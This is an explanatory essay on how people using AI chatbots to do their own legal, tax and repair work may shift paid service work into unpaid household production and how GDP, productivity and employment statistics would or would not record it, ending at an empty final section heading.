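# Doing It Yourself with AI: Effects on Paid Service Work and on GDP, Productivity and Employment Statistics

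## What self-provision is and why GDP leaves it out

Self-provision means producing a service for one's own use, without pay, instead of buying it. People were filling in their own tax returns and fixing their own cars long before computers. Chatbots built on large language models have widened the range of services that someone without training can attempt, particularly in law, tax and repair, where the obstacle is often a lack of knowledge. If enough people do so, some of the work that lawyers, tax preparers and technicians are now paid for will pass to customers who do it themselves. Whether statistics on GDP, productivity and employment would show this shift depends on accounting conventions that took shape in the 1930s and 1940s.

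A woman who wants a will can go to a solicitor, who asks about her family and property, drafts the document and sends a bill. She spends an hour or two in meetings. Statisticians record the bill as household spending on legal services, and it enters GDP. She could also buy a printed form and write the will alone. The will might be worse, she would do all the work, and only the price of the form would enter GDP. With a chatbot, she describes her circumstances, reads a draft, asks for changes and arranges the signing and witnessing. She does less drafting than she would alone but much more work than she would as a solicitor's client. If she pays for a chatbot subscription, it enters GDP, but if she uses a free version, the will does not show up in her spending.

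### The third-person test

Economists treat her unpaid drafting as household production. Ironmonger's *Household Production and the Household Economy* defines this as members of a household producing goods and services for their own consumption, with their own capital and unpaid labour. It is much broader than self-provision with AI and includes the cooking, cleaning and child care that families do for themselves.

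The usual test for telling such work from leisure comes from *Economics of Household Production* (1934), in which the economist Margaret Reid counted an activity as productive if it "might be delegated to a paid worker". The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, applies the same third-person test when it estimates household production. Looking after one's own children passes because many parents pay for child care, while watching television fails because nobody would pay someone else to do it for them. Drafting a will and finding out why a boiler keeps losing pressure also pass.

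Ironmonger points out that under this test all study counts as unproductive, because nobody can learn the piano by paying another person to take the lessons. On a strict reading, someone who spends an evening learning from a chatbot how inheritance tax works, and then twenty minutes writing a will, has produced something only during those twenty minutes. Reid's wording also covers only labour, and Ironmonger would extend it to anything a household could get by renting equipment. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, suggest in passing that an activity might also count as production if a person could hand it to an algorithm. That addition changes nothing for wills and tax returns, since people can already pay human professionals to prepare them.

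Ironmonger also sorts production by who supplies the labour and who supplies the capital. When a household hires a housekeeper, the market supplies the labour and the household supplies the kitchen. At a cash machine, the bank supplies the equipment and the customer does work that a teller once did for wages. Writing a will with a chatbot is similar, because an AI company owns the model and the computers and the user supplies the labour.

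### Households as producers

*A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (Becker 1965) treats households as producers, whereas economic theory had long assigned production to firms and consumption to households. In Becker's account, households combine purchased goods with their own time to produce what they want. Seeing a play, for example, takes the playgoer's evening as well as actors, a script and a theatre. The full cost of anything is therefore its price plus the value of the time it takes. A person can get much the same will by hiring a solicitor or by using a chatbot. The solicitor costs more money and the chatbot takes more of the person's time, so the choice depends partly on how much they value an hour.

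Becker's example of a service moving into the home was shaving. Shaves were still an important part of barbers' sales in the 1920s, but almost none of them by the 1950s, because men had bought safety and electric razors and shaved themselves, which saved them the trip and the wait. Conventional measures showed barbers' productivity barely rising after 1929 and did not include the improvement in shaving. Becker suspected that a measure that also covered shaves at home would have shown progress comparable to that of most goods, though he gave no estimate in the article.

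Becker saw no need for a separate category of leisure, and maintained that economists could reach all their traditional results without one. But without that category, an evening spent on a tax return and an evening at the cinema both count as time away from a job, which makes it hard to tell whether AI gives people more work or less. Gronau (1977), in *Leisure, Home Production, and Work*, split time into paid work, work at home and leisure. Work at home produces things that the market also sells, so a person would pay someone else to do it if the price were low enough. Leisure is worthwhile only if the person does it themselves. Some activities, such as home repairs that a person enjoys, fit both descriptions in part. Gronau's split makes it possible to ask how people use an hour that AI saves them on filling in forms. They may spend it on paid work, another chore or leisure, and only the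 paid work adds directly to GDP.

### What GDP and productivity measure

GDP is the total value added by production in an economy over a period. The UN Statistical Commission's *Updated System of National Accounts (SNA)* (2008) defines value added as the value of a producer's output less the value of the goods and services used up in making it. *Accounting for Household Production* (Landefeld, Fraumeni and Vojtech, 2009) illustrates this with a home-built deck, whose value added would be the finished deck's sale price minus the cost of the wood, nails and varnish. Without the subtraction, statisticians would count the wood twice.

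A will that a solicitor drafts for a client is a final service because the client is its end user, so the purchase counts directly in GDP. When a shop pays the same solicitor to draft a lease, the lease is an intermediate service, an input to the shop's business. The fee still adds to the solicitor's output, but statisticians deduct it as a cost when they calculate the shop's value added.

Nominal GDP values output at current prices. Real GDP uses a price index, or deflator, to remove price changes and track quantities. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked, and the official figures exclude unpaid work at home from both output and hours. Coyle and her co-authors warn that an innovation which moves activity into the household can therefore appear to reduce productivity.

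### The production boundary

In national accounting, the production boundary separates activity that counts towards GDP from activity that does not. The System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard that statistical offices follow, draws this boundary differently from Reid's test. According to the World Bank's *The 2008 SNA*, a summary of the standard's previous edition, goods that households make for their own use fall inside the boundary and services fall outside, except for the work of paid domestic staff and the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves. So in principle GDP includes the potatoes a household grows for itself but not the work of boiling them. The newer edition treats electricity from a household's solar panels as a good made for own use, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation on the Draft 2025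 SNA*. Repairing one's own car remains outside the boundary. Household spending includes the materials people buy for such jobs, but not the value of their labour.

A will that someone writes for themselves is left out of GDP even if the document is considered a good rather than a service. Coyle's *Do-it-yourself digital* notes that "knowledge-capturing products" count when a firm makes them for itself, but not when a household makes them for its own use, as with family photographs.

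The World Bank summary gives timing as one reason for drawing the line there. A farmer can decide after the harvest whether to sell the potatoes or eat them, whereas someone who cooks dinner for the family has decided who will eat it before starting. The summary also mentions a worry that large non-monetary values would swamp the flows economists use to analyse markets, and it describes the boundary as a deliberate compromise. In Coyle's account, the SNA adds that services for own use have limited repercussions for the rest of the economy, that changes in them do not affect tax revenue, and that they have no market prices at which to value them.

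Coyle thinks this reasoning is hard to reconcile with marketisation, the shift from the 1950s onwards in which households began buying many services they had once performed themselves. AI could also challenge it by moving services back into the household. If a household that drafts its own will would otherwise have hired a solicitor, its unpaid work has repercussions for the solicitor's income and the tax the solicitor pays, and the solicitor's usual fee gives at least a rough price for the work. The official reasons are more convincing for work that a household would never have thought of buying.

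Household work has not always been left out of national income. Norway included it in its estimates from 1912 until 1950, when it adopted the United Nations' recommendations, Ironmonger reports. The National Research Council's *Home Production* (2005) describes an early American study that valued housewives' services at 30.7 per cent of market national income in 1909 and 25 per cent in 1918. The British economist Arthur Pigou, however, argued in 1920 that national income should cover only what one could relate to "the measuring rod of money". Simon Kuznets, whose work from 1929 onwards eventually formed the basis of the American accounts, followed precedent and left household services out, but he warned Congress that the resulting figure was a poor guide to the nation's welfare.

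The exception for owner-occupied housing is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of other services that households provide for themselves. Statisticians estimate the rent that owners would otherwise have to pay for their homes and add it to GDP. Without that estimate, GDP would fall whenever a tenant bought the house from the landlord and went on living in it exactly as before. The official justification is that people switch easily between renting and owning, which could have a large effect on measured GDP. Coyle suspects a more practical motive as well, since Britain, which was influential in the postwar debates over the standard, taxed this notional rent until 1963/4. Coyle argues that, in principle, owning a home instead of renting one is no different from using a washing machine at home instead of going to the launderette. The same could be said of preparing one's own will or tax return,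 although far less money is involved.

The current standard, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, keeps its predecessor's basic theoretical framework and leaves the production boundary roughly where it was. Slides on the revision by Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) list unpaid household work among the topics beyond the main sequence of accounts. Statistical offices that value this work do so in a satellite account, a set of estimates kept alongside GDP but not added to it. British figures for 2014, which Coyle reproduces, show £1,018.9 billion of production outside the boundary, compared with £1,817.3 billion inside it.

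### Four changes that look alike

Suppose solicitors draft fewer wills and people with chatbots draft more. Some of these people would otherwise have paid a solicitor. This is replacing self-provision, in which unpaid work takes the place of paid work and a final service drops out of GDP. The household may well spend the saved fee on something else, so the loss to solicitors can be much bigger than the loss to the economy.

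Other people would have gone without a will. Their additional self-provision takes no work from solicitors, and GDP changes only by whatever they pay for the chatbot. An AI company's usage logs can't distinguish them from people who would have paid a solicitor, because both groups ask the same questions and finish with the same document. The logs don't record what each person would have done without the chatbot. Some cases are mixed, such as a person who drafts a will with a chatbot and then pays a solicitor for an hour of checking.

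Firms can also stop buying services. A shop manager who drafts a lease with a chatbot instead of hiring an outside lawyer takes business from the law firm. But the manager draws a salary, so the work is still paid, counts in GDP and is not self-provision. Because the lawyer's fee was an intermediate cost, dropping it moves value added from the law firm to the shop, and the total need not fall. Sole traders are harder to classify. A self-employed plumber who does the business's books earns no wage for it, but the accountant's fee was a business cost, so saving it raises the business's value added. If the plumber also writes a personal will, GDP does not count that work, because the plumber is doing it as a household.

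Automation inside the service firm is different again, because the customer still buys the service. A solicitor who uses AI to draft a will in twenty minutes instead of three hours still sells the will, perhaps at a lower price. The sale still counts in GDP, and solicitors' measured productivity rises. The effect on a trainee seeking a job in a law firm may be the same in every case, since the firm could need fewer juniors whether its own software does the drafting, its business clients do it in-house or households do it at home. A fall in legal employment alone therefore isn't enough to identify the cause. Sales to households are more informative, because they fall when people make their own wills instead of buying them, whereas automation inside the firm gives people no reason to buy fewer.

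## The view that AI hands paid work to the customer

In *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, an essay for the New York Times, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) argues that much of the work now done by paid workers will pass to customers, who will do it themselves, unpaid, with the help of AI. He expects that tasks people used to delegate "will simply move out of the work force and into the household", a shift he says is overlooked in debates about machines replacing workers. The essay opens with Frey asking ChatGPT how to deal with a rat in his garden instead of calling an exterminator. He set the baited cage trap it suggested and enjoyed handling the problem without a professional, although the rat ignored the trap.

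### From wider access to uncounted hours

Frey grants that self-service has benefits. One family used the chatbot Claude to find duplicate charges and coding errors in a hospital bill, which fell from $195,000 to under $33,000. Frey acknowledges that the family might never have had an accountant's help otherwise, in which case its work was additional self-provision and no accountant lost a client. The essay's usage figures also leave it unclear whether people would otherwise have paid for help. More than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health as of January 2026, and nearly three-quarters of the messages in a study of 1.1 million conversations were unrelated to work.

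According to Frey, AI gives more people access to expertise, but that expertise is thinner. A chatbot answers the question its user thinks to ask, while a good accountant points out a deduction the client has never heard of. People may go back to professionals after a poor result, but only if they notice it. Frey could see that the rat was still there, whereas a taxpayer who misses a deduction may never find out and will probably do the next return without an accountant too.

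People also tend to overlook the value of their own time, which Frey calls opportunity cost neglect. They notice the accountant's fee they avoided but not the evening they spent preparing their tax return. Suppose an accountant charges £150 for a return that the client could prepare in six hours with a free chatbot. If the client values an hour at £30, preparing it takes £180 worth of time, so hiring the accountant is cheaper. A client who counts only half the value of that time will put the cost at £90 and prepare the return without the accountant.

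Let *P* be the professional's fee, *K* the cost of the tool, *t* the hours the job would take the customer and *v* the value of an hour to the customer. Doing the job oneself is worthwhile when *K* + *vt* is less than *P*. A customer who counts only a fraction *θ* of the value of their time, with *θ* between 0 and 1, compares *P* with *K* + *θvt* instead. If the fee lies between these two sums, the customer does the job but would have been better off paying the professional.

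Frey's argument that customers end up overburdened depends more on how far people neglect the value of their time than the argument that paid work moves to them. Even customers who weigh their time correctly can take on paid work when AI makes a job quick. But they would do so only when the money saved was worth the time, and they would have less reason to feel overburdened. Frey describes the neglect as well documented but doesn't estimate its size. People who enjoy doing a job themselves, such as setting traps, also give up less than the time spent suggests.

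Nobody adds up these hours, because labour statistics cover the accountant's time but not the client's. Frey also thinks professionals may become harder to find as customers leave, much as staffed checkouts have. Some people who would rather pay could then end up doing the work themselves.

Frey's Financial Times column *AI automation anxiety* applies the argument to bank tellers, whom optimists often cite as proof that automation need not destroy jobs. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and US teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010 (Fortune, 2026). Frey considers this reassurance premature, following the writer David Oks (2026) in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. Mobile banking let customers deposit cheques and send money from home, so they had less need of branches. According to a summary of the column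 by AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, Frey thinks the question to ask about a job is whether the customer can do without it. Automating a worker's task can make the service cheaper and attract more buyers, but this does not help the worker if customers no longer need the service.

### Why households buy the machine and do the work

The idea of a self-service economy is almost half a century old. The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny (1978) used it in *After industrial society?* to challenge a forecast by another sociologist, Daniel Bell, that rich societies would move from making goods to providing services. In a passage that Gershuny quotes in the chapter *Towards a Service Economy?*, Bell predicted that people would spend more on restaurants, travel and entertainment as their incomes rose, and that health and education would grow too. Gershuny (2005) explains in *What do we do in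 Post-industrial Society?* that Bell also assumed technical change would raise productivity in farming and manufacturing but not in services. Bell therefore expected workers who were no longer needed on farms and in factories to find jobs in services.

Gershuny objected that households want clean clothes, journeys and entertainment, but need not buy them as services. Between the 1930s and the 1980s, they increasingly used washing machines, cars and televisions, supplying the labour themselves. Yet service employment kept growing. The 1978 book's chapter *Service Employment and Material Production* attributes this apparent contradiction to two meanings of "service", which can describe a worker's occupation or what a household buys. A designer or an accountant at a car manufacturer has a service occupation, but the household buys a car. Such jobs can multiply while households buy fewer train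 journeys.

Under Bell's assumption about productivity, households also have a reason to buy fewer services. The economist William Baumol described the mechanism, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere or fewer people will become musicians. Suppose factory productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, productivity in a service doesn't grow, and wages in both rise by 2 per cent a year. The labour cost of each factory product stays the same, while the labour cost of the service doubles in about 35 years.

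This can change whether a homeowner hires a gardener to trim a hedge or does it themselves. Suppose the gardener charges £20, nearly all of it wages. An electric trimmer costs £15 per use, spread over its life, and the job takes an hour of the owner's time, worth £10, so hiring the gardener is £5 cheaper. Then wages and the value the owner places on an hour both double, but the price of the trimmer stays the same. The gardener now charges £40, and the owner can do the job for £35, including the value of their time.

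If the owner uses hand shears and the job takes three hours, that time is worth £30 at the old wages and £60 at the new ones, and the gardener is cheaper in both cases. Rising wages raise the value of the owner's time along with the gardener's, so on their own they give people on average pay no reason to do more by hand. Only the equipment becomes cheaper relative to labour. People whose pay rises more slowly than the gardener's fee do have an extra reason to do the job themselves.

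### When the equipment supplies knowledge

Household appliances had little effect on the professions because they replace physical effort, and people hire a solicitor mainly for what the solicitor knows. In a 2005 paper, Gershuny suggested that "video links to live providers or simulacra" might replace some face-to-face consultations between 2000 and 2020. Chatbots that discuss a contract or a blood test fit the description of simulacra, though they arrived a little after that period.

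The cost disease is a weaker explanation for self-provision with AI than it was for appliances, because a chatbot can be free to use. In the hedge example, rising wages favoured the trimmer because its price was a large part of the cost of doing the job yourself. When the tool is free, the customer is mostly comparing their own hours with the professional's, and a general rise in wages raises the value of both. Decades of slow productivity growth may have contributed to high legal fees, which still give people a reason to try doing legal work themselves. But any further shift towards self-provision depends mostly on how many hours AI saves the customer and how many it saves the solicitor.

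A chatbot also serves many purposes. A household had to buy a washing machine to replace the commercial laundry and a car to replace the train, and each purchase took years to become common. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can use the same one to try drafting a will. Self-provision could therefore spread from one service to another much faster than it did with appliances.

A chatbot supplies only advice, though, and many services include more than that. In one example from Frey's column, a homeowner asks a chatbot why the boiler is losing pressure instead of calling an engineer. If opening a valve fixes the problem, the engineer loses a visit. But if a part has failed, the owner still needs someone with the tools and skill to replace it, so the engineer loses only the diagnosis. Similarly, a patient who has used AI to understand a test result may still go to the doctor for treatment.

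The result is also harder to judge. Anyone can see whether a shirt is clean, but a mistake in the wording of a will can go unnoticed until the person who made it has died. This could slow the shift if people distrust work they can't check, or let it go further than it should if they trust that work too easily.

Finally, free AI advice affects other industries differently than appliances did. When households replaced services with appliances, part of their spending moved to manufacturers, who employed people to design, make and sell the appliances. A household that drafts a will with a free chatbot buys almost nothing in place of the lawyer's service, so any jobs the saved fee supports may be unrelated to law or AI.

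### Work that customers choose and work that firms impose

Frey could still have paid an exterminator to deal with the rat, but customers often have less choice. In 1980 the social critic Ivan Illich coined the term "shadow work" for the unpaid work that consumers do as a complement to paid production, which he distinguished from the work people do to provide for themselves. The journalist Craig Lambert took up the term in 2011 and in the 2015 book *Shadow Work*, which lists tasks that customers have taken over from employees, such as pumping petrol, booking travel and checking in their own luggage. Lambert worried about the loss of time, entry-level jobs and casual social contact. Under Illich's distinction, scanning groceries at a self-checkout is shadow work, while writing one's own will is closer to providing for oneself.

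In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Coyle describes a "time tax" on customers from digital technology, as they struggle with chatbots that can't answer their question and search through countless insurance policies on comparison sites. Coyle asks whether shops with automated checkouts charge lower prices or give better service than others, and sees little evidence that consumers have gained. The commentary also mentions people who file their taxes with software instead of paying an accountant. They avoid the accountant's whole fee, but when a supermarket removes its cashiers, it saves the wages, and shoppers gain only if it passes on some of the saving or the queues get shorter.

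Gershuny's 2005 figures suggest that work imposed by firms can be substantial. Averaged over all British adults and all days, unpaid work rose from 196 to 224 minutes a day between 1961 and 2001, while paid work fell from about 280 to 205. Unpaid work on food and housing, where households had acquired most of their appliances, fell from 159 minutes to 147. Child care and related work at home doubled from 12 minutes to 24. The biggest increase was in shopping and related travel, from 25 minutes to 52. Gershuny attributes this to self-service supermarkets, which cut their costs by leaving customers to drive to bigger and more distant shops, find the goods and queue to pay. Shoppers could often have kept using a smaller shop, at least for a time, so it is not always clear whether this work was imposed or chosen.

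Frey's essay treats these cases as one. It opens with a customer who decides against hiring a professional, but it also claims that self-service raises labour productivity and corporate profits. The claim is plausible for a supermarket, which sells the same groceries with fewer paid hours. An exterminator whose customers set their own traps loses sales as well as hours, and there is no obvious reason for productivity or profits to rise.

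### What the view predicts

Coyle (2026) judges in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* that digital technology has so far mainly moved activity from paid to unpaid work. If AI continues this shift on the scale Frey expects, households should buy fewer simple wills, tax returns and diagnostic visits than they would without AI. Purchases should fall most where customers lack only knowledge, and less where the job also requires a licence, special tools or practical skill. If people used chatbots heavily for legal questions but purchases of legal services did not fall, that would suggest they were doing additional work themselves rather than replacing paid services.

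On this view, employment should fall too, particularly in firms that serve households. Banks kept employing tellers for decades after the first cash machines, so a few years of stable employment would not refute the view. A fall in employment would not confirm it unless sales to households also fell, because firms can also cut jobs by automating the work or by having customers do part of it while still buying from the firm, as supermarkets did.

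The third and least certain prediction is that people will spend more hours on unpaid work. A customer with a chatbot may need far less time than the professional did. Frey expects more hours because the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that washing machines led families to wash clothes more often and to a higher standard. People with chatbots might likewise contest bills and rewrite wills that they would once have left alone. But *Post-industrious society* (Gershuny and Fisher, 2014) reports that the total time people in developed economies spend on unpaid work has not fallen over the decades measured, although its content may have changed a great deal. Households might make room for legal and tax work by spending less time on other chores, in which case the total would not rise. The shift would then appear only in time-use surveys detailed enough to separate paperwork and repairs from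 cooking and cleaning.

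## The view that paid services will hold their ground or grow

Gershuny described households that bought washing machines and did their own laundry. These households also began to pay for meals, child care and nursing that families had once provided themselves. Economists' several explanations for this marketisation give some reason to doubt that people will use AI to do for themselves what they now pay others to do. Professionals who use AI may also lower their prices enough to attract new clients, and people who start with a chatbot may end up hiring someone.

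### Why work left the home

Ngai and Pissarides (2006), in *Trends in Hours and Economic Growth*, explain marketisation by differences in productivity growth. A restaurant dinner is a close substitute for a home-cooked one, so people gain by moving work to whichever side is improving faster. In their model, the growth rate of paid hours minus the growth rate of unpaid hours, for a given kind of output, equals

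(*σ* − 1)(*m* − *h*)

where *m* and *h* are the yearly growth in productivity in the market and at home, and *σ* measures how readily people switch between the two. Economists commonly set *σ* between 1.5 and 2.3. If it is 2, and productivity grows by 2 per cent a year in restaurants and 1 per cent in home kitchens, paid cooking hours will grow one percentage point a year faster than unpaid ones. If home kitchens improved faster than restaurants, cooking would move back home.

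American households had largely stopped growing their own food and making their own clothes by about 1930, but they kept providing their own services for longer. Productivity in services grew slowly, so the economy devoted more and more hours to them, and some of those hours were unpaid.

Ngai and Pissarides assume that productivity grows faster in the market than at home. Their model doesn't explain why, and they admit that hard evidence is difficult to find. They reason that firms can copy households' methods, but households can't copy firms' methods. For example, a restaurant can buy a domestic oven, but few families could install a commercial kitchen. AI makes this assumption less safe for services that are mostly knowledge, because a solicitor and a client can use much the same chatbot. If clients gain more from it than solicitors do, the same formula predicts that legal work will move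 into the home.

Besides productivity, established patterns of work and spending may affect how much households pay for services. Freeman and Schettkat (2002), in *Marketization of Production and the US-Europe Employment Gap*, found that Americans worked 53.6 hours a week and West Germans 54.6, including unpaid work. But 59 per cent of the American hours were paid, compared with 48 per cent of the German ones. Germans spent 2.2 hours a week more preparing meals, while Americans spent more of their budgets in restaurants. Differences in pay and benefits explained little of this. Freeman and Schettkat suggest instead that each pattern sustains itself. Where meals and child care are easy to buy, educated women can work full time, and their spending creates jobs for less skilled workers. If these services are harder to buy, women do more of the work at home and fewer of those jobs exist. These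 patterns might slow a shift towards self-provision, but the German figures also show that a rich country can keep much of its work unpaid.

In the United States, marketisation has continued into the AI era. Coyle and colleagues report that eight categories of paid work with household substitutes, including child care, home health care and food services, grew from about 11 per cent of non-farm employment in 1990 to 15.7 per cent in 2025. A chatbot can't look after a child or bathe a patient, so growth in these jobs is weak evidence about the future of paid will-writing and tax preparation. Coyle and her co-authors cite the figure to show how much paid work households could now take back.

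### Specialists and complicated wants

An explanation based on skill is more relevant to law and accountancy. Buera and Kaboski (2009) point out in *The Rise of the Service Economy* that services rose from 60 to 80 per cent of American value added in the decades after 1950, and that skill-intensive industries accounted for the whole increase. Legal services, accounting, banking and health care grew, while the share of low-skill services declined.

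In their model, people satisfy simple wants first and add more complicated ones as their incomes rise. They can meet each want by buying a service or by doing the work themselves. Other things being equal, they prefer to do it themselves because the result suits them better. For example, someone who drives can leave when they like instead of waiting for a bus. But a specialist works faster, and this advantage grows as the task becomes more complicated. Every skill takes time to learn, so nobody trains in more than one, and an accountant is no better at drafting a will than other people without legal training.

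Let a home-made service be worth 1 to the customer and a bought one *b*, which is less than 1. The customer produces *A* units of the service an hour and could earn a wage of *w*, while the specialist produces *S* units and earns *s*. The customer does the work at home when

1 − *b* ≥ *λ*(*w*/*A* − *s*/*S*)

where *λ* converts money into satisfaction. The left side is the benefit of having the service tailored, and the bracket is the labour cost that buying it saves. If a tax return takes the customer ten hours at £20 an hour and an accountant two hours at £50, buying saves £100. Richer people want more complicated services, on which the saving is larger, so they buy more of what they consume.

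AI reduces this saving. If it cut the customer's time to three hours and the accountant's to one, buying would save only £10, and a slight preference for keeping one's finances private would be enough to make the customer do the work themselves. Even if AI only halved both times, the saving would fall from £100 to £50. Buera and Kaboski allow for some services returning to the home as productivity rises generally, and give blood-pressure checks and home dialysis as examples.

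AI also undermines the assumption that each skill requires separate training, because a chatbot offers passable knowledge of many fields. How far this erodes the specialist's advantage depends on the task. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), who work for the AI company micro1, collected results from tests of legal AI. On the company Harvey's benchmark of long legal assignments, the best system fully completed about 7 per cent of tasks in May 2026 and 25 per cent in October. In another evaluation of the same benchmark, the best model without specialised legal software met about 83 per cent of the individual requirements. Lawyers therefore still have a large advantage on long assignments where one omission can spoil the result, but this advantage is shrinking quickly, and many household tasks are much simpler.

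Buera and Kaboski's reasoning suggests that specialists who lose simple work will find harder work, because customers will want more complicated things as they get richer. That can happen only if there are still services in which specialists are well ahead of customers who use AI. Some services also need more than skill, since even a patient who understands radiology as well as a radiologist can't afford a scanner. *The Rise of Services* (Buera, Kaboski and Zhao, 2019) reproduces the whole rise in the American service share with a model in which the growing scale of service providers is also a major cause.

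### When cheaper professionals get more work

AI can reduce professionals' costs too. Whether they then find more work depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. A price cut increases customers' total spending if the elasticity is above one and reduces it if it is below one.

Suppose a law firm sells 100 wills a year at £300 each, and each takes three hours. AI halves the time, and the firm halves its fee. If it now sells 150 wills, the work takes 225 hours instead of 300, and the firm needs fewer staff. At 200 wills it needs 300 hours again, and at 250 it needs 375. The firm needs more labour only if sales more than double, which is also when clients' total spending rises above the original £30,000.

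The calculation assumes that the firm passes on its whole saving. If it cut the fee by only a tenth, sales would still have to double to keep everyone busy, which is unlikely with such a small discount. The remaining work must also need people, so *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds a second condition to elastic demand, that technology can't easily replace the human skills involved. In the simulations in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), firms could fill posts with either AI or people. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand was 1.5, by 0.7 points when it was 4 and by 0.3 points when it was 8. An elasticity above the usual threshold of one was therefore not enough to protect workers when AI could take the new posts as well.

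So far, big American law firms have become more expensive. Zhang and colleagues report that lawyers' rates rose in 2025 by about 9 per cent at the hundred largest firms and by 7.3 per cent across a broader sample. They explain this with a model in which the clients who care most about price leave as cheaper alternatives improve, so a firm can profitably charge its remaining clients more even though it does less work. Midsize firms, however, gained work, with hours up by roughly 5 per cent in the second half of 2025. These firms serve many businesses, so their rates are a poor guide to what a high-street solicitor charges for a will.

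A lower fee attracts customers, but as free chatbots improve, fewer people are willing to pay any given fee. If half of the 250 people who would have paid £150 for a will wrote their own instead, the firm would sell 125 wills and need about 188 hours of work, compared with 300 originally. An elasticity estimate from before chatbots could therefore lead to overly optimistic job forecasts, even if it was accurate at the time.

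### People who now go without help

Paid services may have the most room to grow among people who have never hired a professional. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) argues that AI will expand legal work the way efficient steam engines expanded the use of coal. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that better engines made coal power worthwhile in more industries, so Britain burned more coal. Chang sees similar unmet demand in law, where 92 per cent of low-income Americans' civil legal problems receive inadequate help or none. Chang also expects clients to demand more thorough work as it becomes cheaper, and lawyers to take on new tasks such as checking what AI has written.

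However, unmet need does not always become paid demand. Chang concedes that a family in poverty might be unable to afford a lawyer even if the hourly fee fell from $250 to $25, and looks to legal aid instead. If AI cut the labour cost of defending a tenant by 80 per cent, a clinic could represent five tenants for what it now spends on one. The tenants would benefit greatly, but a clinic with a fixed budget would employ no more lawyers than before. The Jevons paradox is also an extreme outcome. A review of energy use that Chang cites found that extra consumption typically offset 20 to 40 per cent of an efficiency gain, and that price effects in oil markets offset another 20 to 30 per cent, so total use would still fall.

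In a Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives, Gautam Mukunda describes these unserved customers as a missing market. People can hire a lawyer for $100 an hour or for $2,000, but not for $10, so for most unmet needs the alternative to AI is no help. This is a good reason to expect that much of the legal work people do with chatbots is work they would not have paid a lawyer to do. But lawyers gain new business from it only if some of these people go on to hire one.

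Zhang and colleagues' model helps to show when paid services might hold their ground or grow. A person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, pursue it alone or drop it. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 80 per cent of the time, while someone acting alone wins 40 per cent of the time and spends $2,000 worth of effort on drafting. People then drop claims worth less than $5,000, handle those between $5,000 and $7,500 themselves, and hire a lawyer for anything larger. If AI halves the cost of drafting, the range that people handle themselves widens to between $2,500 and $10,000. Lawyers lose no work on the claims between $2,500 and $5,000, which people would otherwise have dropped, but they do lose the claims between $7,500 and $10,000.

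People often don't know what their legal claims are worth, but this model assumes they know from the start, so better AI never sends anyone to a lawyer. An employee who thinks a dismissal was merely unfair may learn from a chatbot that it was unlawful and that the claim could be worth $20,000, which makes hiring a lawyer the best choice. A chatbot may also advise someone who asks about a changing mole to see a doctor. Chatbots can also prevent visits by explaining that a claim is hopeless or a rash is harmless, and how often each happens is an open question.

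When people use AI to sue without a lawyer, they can also create work for the other side's lawyers. The number of people suing without a lawyer in American federal courts has risen sharply, and *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that complaints flagged as AI-written were more likely than others to come from first-time filers. A company facing such a suit will usually pay a lawyer to respond, whether or not the claim has merit.

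A professional may also sell part of a job to a customer who does the rest. Coyle writes that a British lawyer might charge £12,000 to obtain probate and administer a dead parent's estate, and that AI can increasingly complete much of the paperwork for free. A family could do the paperwork with AI and pay the lawyer for a few hours of checking. The lawyer gains a client if the family would otherwise have managed alone, but loses most of the £12,000 if they would have paid for the full service.

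### Licences, liability and trust

Regulation protects some paid work. American states restrict who may practise law, although Chang reports that at least a dozen, including Utah, California and Arizona, have begun to explore reforms. People can still write their own wills or represent themselves in court, and the restrictions may even push more people to do so by keeping out cheaper providers. Licensing protects professionals better when the customer cannot finish the job without them, as when a patient needs a prescription.

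Clients also pay for someone to take responsibility for the work. A solicitor who makes a costly mistake can face a negligence claim, and insurance may cover the loss, whereas people who relied on a chatbot will probably bear the loss themselves. This protection is worth far more on a large estate than on a parking fine. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume, as an idea to test, that clients become less willing to let their lawyers use AI as the value at stake rises. Liability may therefore help professionals keep their most valuable work even if customers take over small jobs.

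Some customers want to deal with a person, perhaps for reassurance during a divorce or an illness. But they don't always have good reason to trust professionals. Buyers can't easily judge the quality of services such as car repair and financial advice, even afterwards. Economists call these credence goods, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) notes that experts who sell them regularly exploit customers' ignorance to overcharge them, which keeps some customers away. A car owner who can check a diagnosis with a chatbot may need the mechanic's opinion less but feel safer paying for the repair. The same paper cites surveys in which 62 to 74 per cent of younger American adults used generative AI to manage their finances, so the wish for a human adviser is far from universal.

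### What should happen if this view is right

If this view is right, households' real spending on professional services should hold steady or rise even as they do more for themselves. American spending on legal services fits this so far. Zhang and colleagues calculate that real household spending on these services was 12.1 per cent above its 2010–19 trend in 2025. But it was already 8.7 per cent above trend in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't have caused most of the gap.

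If this view is right, professionals should also sell fewer routine documents and more checking, representation and complicated advice, and more of their clients should be people who have never hired a professional before. If the elasticity argument is correct, sales should grow most for the services whose fees fall most. Some chatbot users should also become clients. Researchers could test this by asking new clients whether they consulted AI first and whether they would have come without it.

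Employment should hold up where people still do most of the work, but it may not for trainees, because a firm can automate their routine drafting even while its sales grow. Households could buy fewer simple wills without contradicting this view, as long as they bought more of other services from the same professions. A lasting fall in households' total purchases from lawyers and accountants, beyond what a recession could explain, would be strong evidence against it.

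## The view that the output continues but disappears from the statistics

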